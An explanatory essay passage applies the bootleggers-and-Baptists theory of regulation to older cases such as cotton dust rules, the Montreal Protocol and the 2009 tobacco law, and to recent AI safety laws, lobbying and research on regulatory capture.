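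Yandle expected bootleggers to stay out of sight, but a super PAC that spends millions attacking one candidate is easy to see. Lobbying is less visible, and spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company among the big spenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 election cycle. By early December Congress had not passed a frontier safety law, which suits companies that want no new duties. It had also not overridden the states' laws, though an override was what Leading the Future most wanted.

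## What the cases share, where they differ and how the theory can be tested

The four AI cases are too recent to judge by their results, but we can compare them with the older cases by asking who wanted the rule, who stood to pay for it and which clause mattered most.

| Case | Moral advocates | Firms that gain | Firms that lose | Decisive clause | Stated goal met? | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
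| Dry counties in Arkansas | Churches | Liquor stores in wet counties | Shops that want to sell alcohol in dry counties | Petitions need 38% of registered voters | Uncertain | Since the 1940s in many counties, though about a dozen have gone wet since 2006 |
| Scrubbers, 1977 | Environmental groups | Eastern coal producers, scrubber makers | Western coal producers, utilities | Percentage reduction from untreated coal | Partly: new plants were cleaner, but old ones kept running | Clause removed in 1990; new plants still needed scrubbers in 2016 |
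| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Environmental groups | DuPont and other makers of substitutes | CFC makers without substitutes | Falling limits on CFCs | Yes | Since 1987, and much stricter |
| Tobacco law, 2009 | Health groups | Philip Morris | Smaller cigarette brands, later e-cigarette makers | No review for products on sale by February 2007 | Uncertain | Since 2009 |
| California and New York AI laws | AI safety groups | Perhaps Anthropic, slightly | Less careful large developers | Main duties start at $500 million in revenue | Too early to tell | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |
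| Illinois and Massachusetts AI bills | AI safety groups | Auditors, evaluators, careful developers | Large developers new to outside checks | Outside audits or evaluations | Too early to tell | Illinois audits start in 2028; Massachusetts undecided |
| Federal testing of AI models | AI safety groups | Developers that can pass easily | Developers whose models fail or wait in a queue | Power to block a release | No law yet | – |
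| Limits on open-weight models | People who fear misuse | Developers of closed models | Open-weight developers, chip and cloud companies | Duty to control every copy | No binding limit yet | – |

The older cases differ most in whether the rule did what its moral supporters wanted. All four had a bootlegger, so the presence of one can't explain the difference. A better explanation is what the bootlegger was selling. DuPont made money when the rule worked, while the liquor stores, the eastern coal producers and Philip Morris needed their customers to keep buying as before.

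Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the reasoning also applies to AI. An auditor gets paid whether or not its audits make models safer, so a developer that loses customers to careless rivals has a stronger interest than the auditor in a rule that restrains those rivals.

### How the three claims hold up

Arkansas provides the best evidence that a coalition wins more often than either group alone, because Horpedahl counted failures as well as successes. California's two bills also support this claim. But in both places the firms may have backed the side that was going to win anyway. And in 2026, support from several large AI companies and many safety groups was not enough to get a federal law through Congress.

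There is less evidence on how firms do without moral advocates. OpenAI supported the Illinois liability shield, apparently without any AI safety group on its side, and the bill never left committee. That fits the theory, although experts had thought the bill unlikely to pass anyway.

The claim that firms shape the details has the most support. EPA kept the emissions ceiling that eastern coal producers wanted and environmental groups opposed. Congress exempted menthol from the ban on flavoured cigarettes, which many people saw as a concession made in exchange for Philip Morris's support. Audit requirements were dropped from the California and New York laws. Firms don't always keep what they win, though. The slow timetable that DuPont wanted for CFCs lasted about three years, until governments agreed to a full phase-out.

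Durability is harder to judge. All four of the older rules survive at least in part, but so do many laws that no coalition defends. The ban on smoking on airliners passed despite the tobacco industry's opposition and is still in force. To support the theory, researchers would have to show that rules with a bootlegger last longer than similar rules without one, and these cases don't allow that comparison.

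### Four objections

Almost any rule makes somebody richer, so a theory that required only a winner could explain almost any law. Finding a firm that gained from a rule is therefore weak evidence that a coalition produced it. Suppose that coalitions produced 100 rules and had no part in another 100, and that a firm gained from all of the first group and 90 of the second. Finding a firm that gained from some new rule would then multiply the odds that a coalition produced it by only 100/90, or about 1.1.

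Now suppose that a firm had asked in writing for the clause that benefited it, and that this happened for 60 of the coalition's rules and 10 of the others. Finding such a letter would multiply the odds that a coalition produced the rule by six. The theory is therefore worth using only when there is evidence that the firm pressed for the rule.

The theory can mostly do without motives because it describes roles. This largely answers another objection, that nobody can observe motives. Investigators can observe what a company asks for when its profits and the public interest conflict. Secret payments of the kind Shogren modelled are a more serious problem because they hide who is playing which role.

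The famous cases are also a biased sample, because economists retell the stories that fit the theory, such as that of the scrubbers, and rarely discuss safety rules that passed without help from industry. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing cases before looking for coalitions, for example by studying every AI safety bill from one legislative session, including those that died in committee. Price and Yandle did something similar when they studied Sunday closing laws in every state.

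The most serious objection to the theory is that a firm that joins the coalition late may just be softening a rule it can't stop. DuPont and Philip Morris both resisted regulation for years, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before it accepted audits in Illinois.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year with no rule, $80 million under a mild rule and $60 million under a strict one. If it fights, the strict rule passes with probability p, and otherwise nothing passes. Its expected profit is then

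100 − 40p

This is less than 80 whenever p is above one half. A company that thinks the strict rule is more likely than not will therefore campaign for the mild one. In public, it will look just like a bootlegger, even though the mild rule costs it $20 million a year.

Once the threat has passed, a company that was limiting its losses should welcome repeal of the mild rule, whereas a company that profits from the rule should defend it. But a company can move from the first position to the second once it has paid for the equipment a rule requires, because repeal would then mainly help competitors that haven't. This seems to have happened in the American textile industry.

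### Cotton dust and share prices

In the early 1980s, some economists thought that people were not suspicious enough of environmental and safety rules. Pashigian, in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, complained that people still treated environmental regulation as an exception, even though studies in other fields had shown private interests using public power to enrich themselves. Economists could use share prices to check whether a rule benefits a company, because investors should pay more for its shares when they learn of a coming rule that will raise its profits.

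The best-known dispute over such a test concerns cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis in textile workers. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on dust in textile plants. Employers had to install ventilation, modernise equipment and change practices such as floor sweeping, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*. They had four years to comply and had to provide respirators until then. The standard took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981.

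Economists measure the market's reaction with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market as a whole, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a and b come from the company's past prices. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market (so b is 1.2 and a is zero), and the market rises by 2 percent, the share should rise by 2.4 percent. If it rises by 4 percent on the day of an announcement, the abnormal return is 1.6 percent.

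Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, used this method and concluded that the cotton dust standard had made textile companies more valuable. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, re-examined the question and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, describe how the two studies differed.

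| | Maloney and McCormick | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Events | One: the standard's arrival in 1980 | 17 steps in the standard's development |
| Returns | Monthly, over twelve months | Daily |
| Firms | 14 textile firms, cotton and man-made fibre | Textile firms, with larger and smaller cotton firms compared |
| Result | Gains for both cotton and man-made fibre firms | Between no effect and a loss; best estimate a 23% fall for cotton firms |
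| Larger firms | Could gain at the expense of smaller ones | No advantage |

The length of the period probably explains much of the disagreement. Over a whole year, textile shares also respond to interest rates, the price of cotton and competition from imports. If the standard raised the price of cotton cloth, makers of man-made fibres could well have gained along with the more efficient cotton mills. But shares in both groups would also have risen if 1980 was a good year for textile shares in general.

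Daily returns leave much less room for other news. Studying 17 events also captures more of the standard's effect, because investors had known for years that it might come, and share prices must already have reflected some of its cost by 1980. But the effect of each event is small, and Hughes and colleagues found that none was significant on its own. If all 17 had moved prices equally, a total fall of 23 percent would need a fall of only about 1.5 percent each time, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary share price movements.

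Adding the events together makes a real effect easier to detect because random movements partly cancel. If the typical random movement around each event is 3 percent, the typical total over 17 events is about 12 percent (3 × √17), compared with 51 percent if every movement went the same way. A 23 percent fall would then be about twice the typical random total. This is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence of a real effect, consistent with the cautious range Hughes and colleagues gave.

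They also had an economic reason to expect losses. Foreign mills could quickly sell more cloth in the United States, so American mills could not raise prices much to cover the cost of the standard. In the first section's example, the large firm gained most when the small firm set the price. Here foreign producers, who didn't have to follow OSHA's rules, had much of the power to set prices. The later study is more convincing for this reason as well as for its method.

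Even so, large textile companies ended up defending the standard. Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that it had improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected, though the cost still far exceeded the value workers placed on the benefits, and there were cheaper ways to protect them. Large firms now appeared to have a vested interest in keeping the standard as it was. This is compatible with the losses that Hughes and colleagues found, because share prices reflected how investors expected the rule to affect profits, and by 1984 the large firms had already spent the money to comply.

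Feroz and colleagues compared the firms' revenue with their costs, assets and equity over a longer period, from 1974 to 1991. Surviving firms became more efficient after 1980, especially the large ones. The number of small textile-mill companies in their data fell by 43 percent, compared with 24 percent for large ones. Among clothing makers, however, large companies disappeared about as fast as small ones. The study had no comparison group of unregulated firms, and the researchers acknowledged they couldn't properly test whether the change was due to chance. Foreign competition would probably have closed some of the older and dustier mills anyway.

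Share prices are less useful for the AI laws of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded at the time, and a state law on frontier models would hardly move the share price of a company as large as Google's parent. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* points out that even with suitable shares, it is complicated to choose the right period and work out whether the rule has changed the companies' risks.

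### Comparing drafts with requests

Written records can show influence that share prices can't. A researcher would list what each company and advocacy group requested before a new draft appeared, then check which requests legislators adopted and which they refused. The refusals matter because a company that got 8 of its 20 requests has had little special influence if its opponents also got 40 percent of theirs.

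Requests that only one company made are the most informative. For SB 1047, the best example is Anthropic's proposal that courts should consider the quality of a developer's safety plan.

Federal agencies make this work easier because they must invite and consider public comments on proposed regulations. But a mention in the agency's reply is poor evidence that a comment had influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from wealthy groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

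Earlier findings differ on how much comments matter. Yackee and others found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments found at best a weak relationship between what people requested and what the rules contained. A match between the two does not establish influence, because the agency may have had the same idea independently.

### Research on the AI industry's influence

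Much of what companies do to influence policy leaves no public record, so some researchers have asked insiders. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

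| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| The industry's status in policymakers' eyes | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak regulation or none at all, rather than the strict rules Andreessen had warned about. Most also thought American AI policy did not yet amount to regulatory capture.

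Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. This may have increased the counts. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. They are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls bootleggers and Baptists a theory of regulatory capture and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists doesn't always lead to capture. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The Montreal Protocol would not count as capture, because it protected the ozone layer. It is harder to tell whether an AI law harms the public interest, since the experts named 14 different goals for regulating AI.

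Later work examines safety as a justification more closely. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. Yew and Judge (2025), as summarised by Tran and colleagues, show how technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Metcalf's argument is closer to Andreessen's warning about cartels, while Yew and Judge's is closer to the fears of Wei and colleagues' experts.

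*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. The catalogue is useful, but it can't show how common each tactic is, because journalists can only report the lobbying they find out about.

Tran and colleagues tested the more specific suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites.

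This is evidence against the idea that companies win through the volume of research in their comments. The study measured what people submitted, not what agencies did with it, so it doesn't show that companies' comments have little effect. Companies may also leave the detailed legal arguments to their trade associations, or make their case in meetings. The businesses that cited their own research relied mostly on papers that had not been peer reviewed (75 of 117 citations).

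### A weak rule that makes products less safe

Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, among other outcomes, a law that shifts duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that use those models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of what such a law could do. In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and decides how much safety to build in. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can add more safety. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

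A simple example shows how the rule can backfire. Let b be the safety the developer builds in and s the safety of the finished product. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of s, and the cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added. Then

developer's profit = s − b²

specialist's profit = s − (s − b)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.5, because adding more safety would cost more than it brings in. The finished product has a safety of 1.

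Now suppose a regulator requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1 they already reach, but sets no requirement for the developer. The developer can then build in no safety at all, because the specialist must add the full 0.9 to sell anything and still makes a small profit. Without the rule, a specialist in that position would add only 0.5, and the developer would lose revenue. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the developer better off.

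| Rule | Safety the developer builds in | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and finished product 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last row shows how requirements on both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off. Without a rule, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of its own work but shares the revenue with the other. The requirements force both to do more, and each gains from the other's extra work.

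The example fixes each company's share of the revenue. In the full model, the companies negotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule, and Laufer and colleagues show that a weak rule on specialists alone can still backfire under a wide range of conditions. Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more and that penalties are high enough to make everyone comply. If customers don't care about safety, the developer has little reason to invest in it even without the rule, so there is less investment for the rule to reduce.

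A large developer could thus be the bootlegger behind a weak safety rule for its own customers. The state laws on frontier AI avoid this danger by placing their main duties on developers.

### Questions to ask of an AI safety clause

Bills contain too many clauses to investigate them all. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers a computer-assisted way to score how much a proposal emphasises safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. The scores can help someone sort through hundreds of bills, but by design they don't measure whether a policy would work. The 2009 tobacco law would presumably have scored well on public health, and the date that protected existing cigarettes took up very little of its text. Asking a few questions about individual clauses is more likely to reveal such a provision.

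*Does the rule require a result or a method?* A test that any safe model can pass leaves developers free to find cheaper ways to make models safe. A rule that requires a particular technique or type of evaluator may protect whoever already has it. But results are difficult to measure in AI, and an audit against a company's own safety plan only checks whether the company achieved a result it chose itself.

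*Whom does it exempt?* An exemption for existing models would protect incumbents, while one for small developers would help their smaller competitors, at least at first. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and a threshold fixed in computing operations will then cover companies with a quarter of the budget. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models, and the revenue thresholds in the state laws go some way towards this.

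*Who writes the rule, and who updates it?* Outdated rules can protect incumbents just as strict ones can, and whoever can revise a rule is the natural target for lobbying. Ball proposes that several private bodies compete to certify developers under government oversight. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The proposal includes safeguards against bodies competing by being lenient, which critics feared would happen under Anthropic's leaked draft.

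Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would mostly leave the job to courts, which can apply long-standing law on negligence and fraud to new technology. Dickinson argues that special laws for new technologies tend to entrench incumbents, because the largest companies help write them. This is also an argument against the Illinois liability shield, which would have replaced general law with a special rule for AI companies. But courts usually act after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

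*Would a rule's moral supporters want it if no firm gained?* Safety groups would almost certainly want independent evaluations even if no developer gained from them. It is less clear that they would want a ban on distillation, because the ban would apply regardless of how dangerous a model was. The duty to control every copy of a model is harder to judge. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe might well want it even if closed developers gained nothing, so the profits of those developers are not a good enough reason to reject it. A better reason is that it would ban harmless open-weight models along with dangerous ones.
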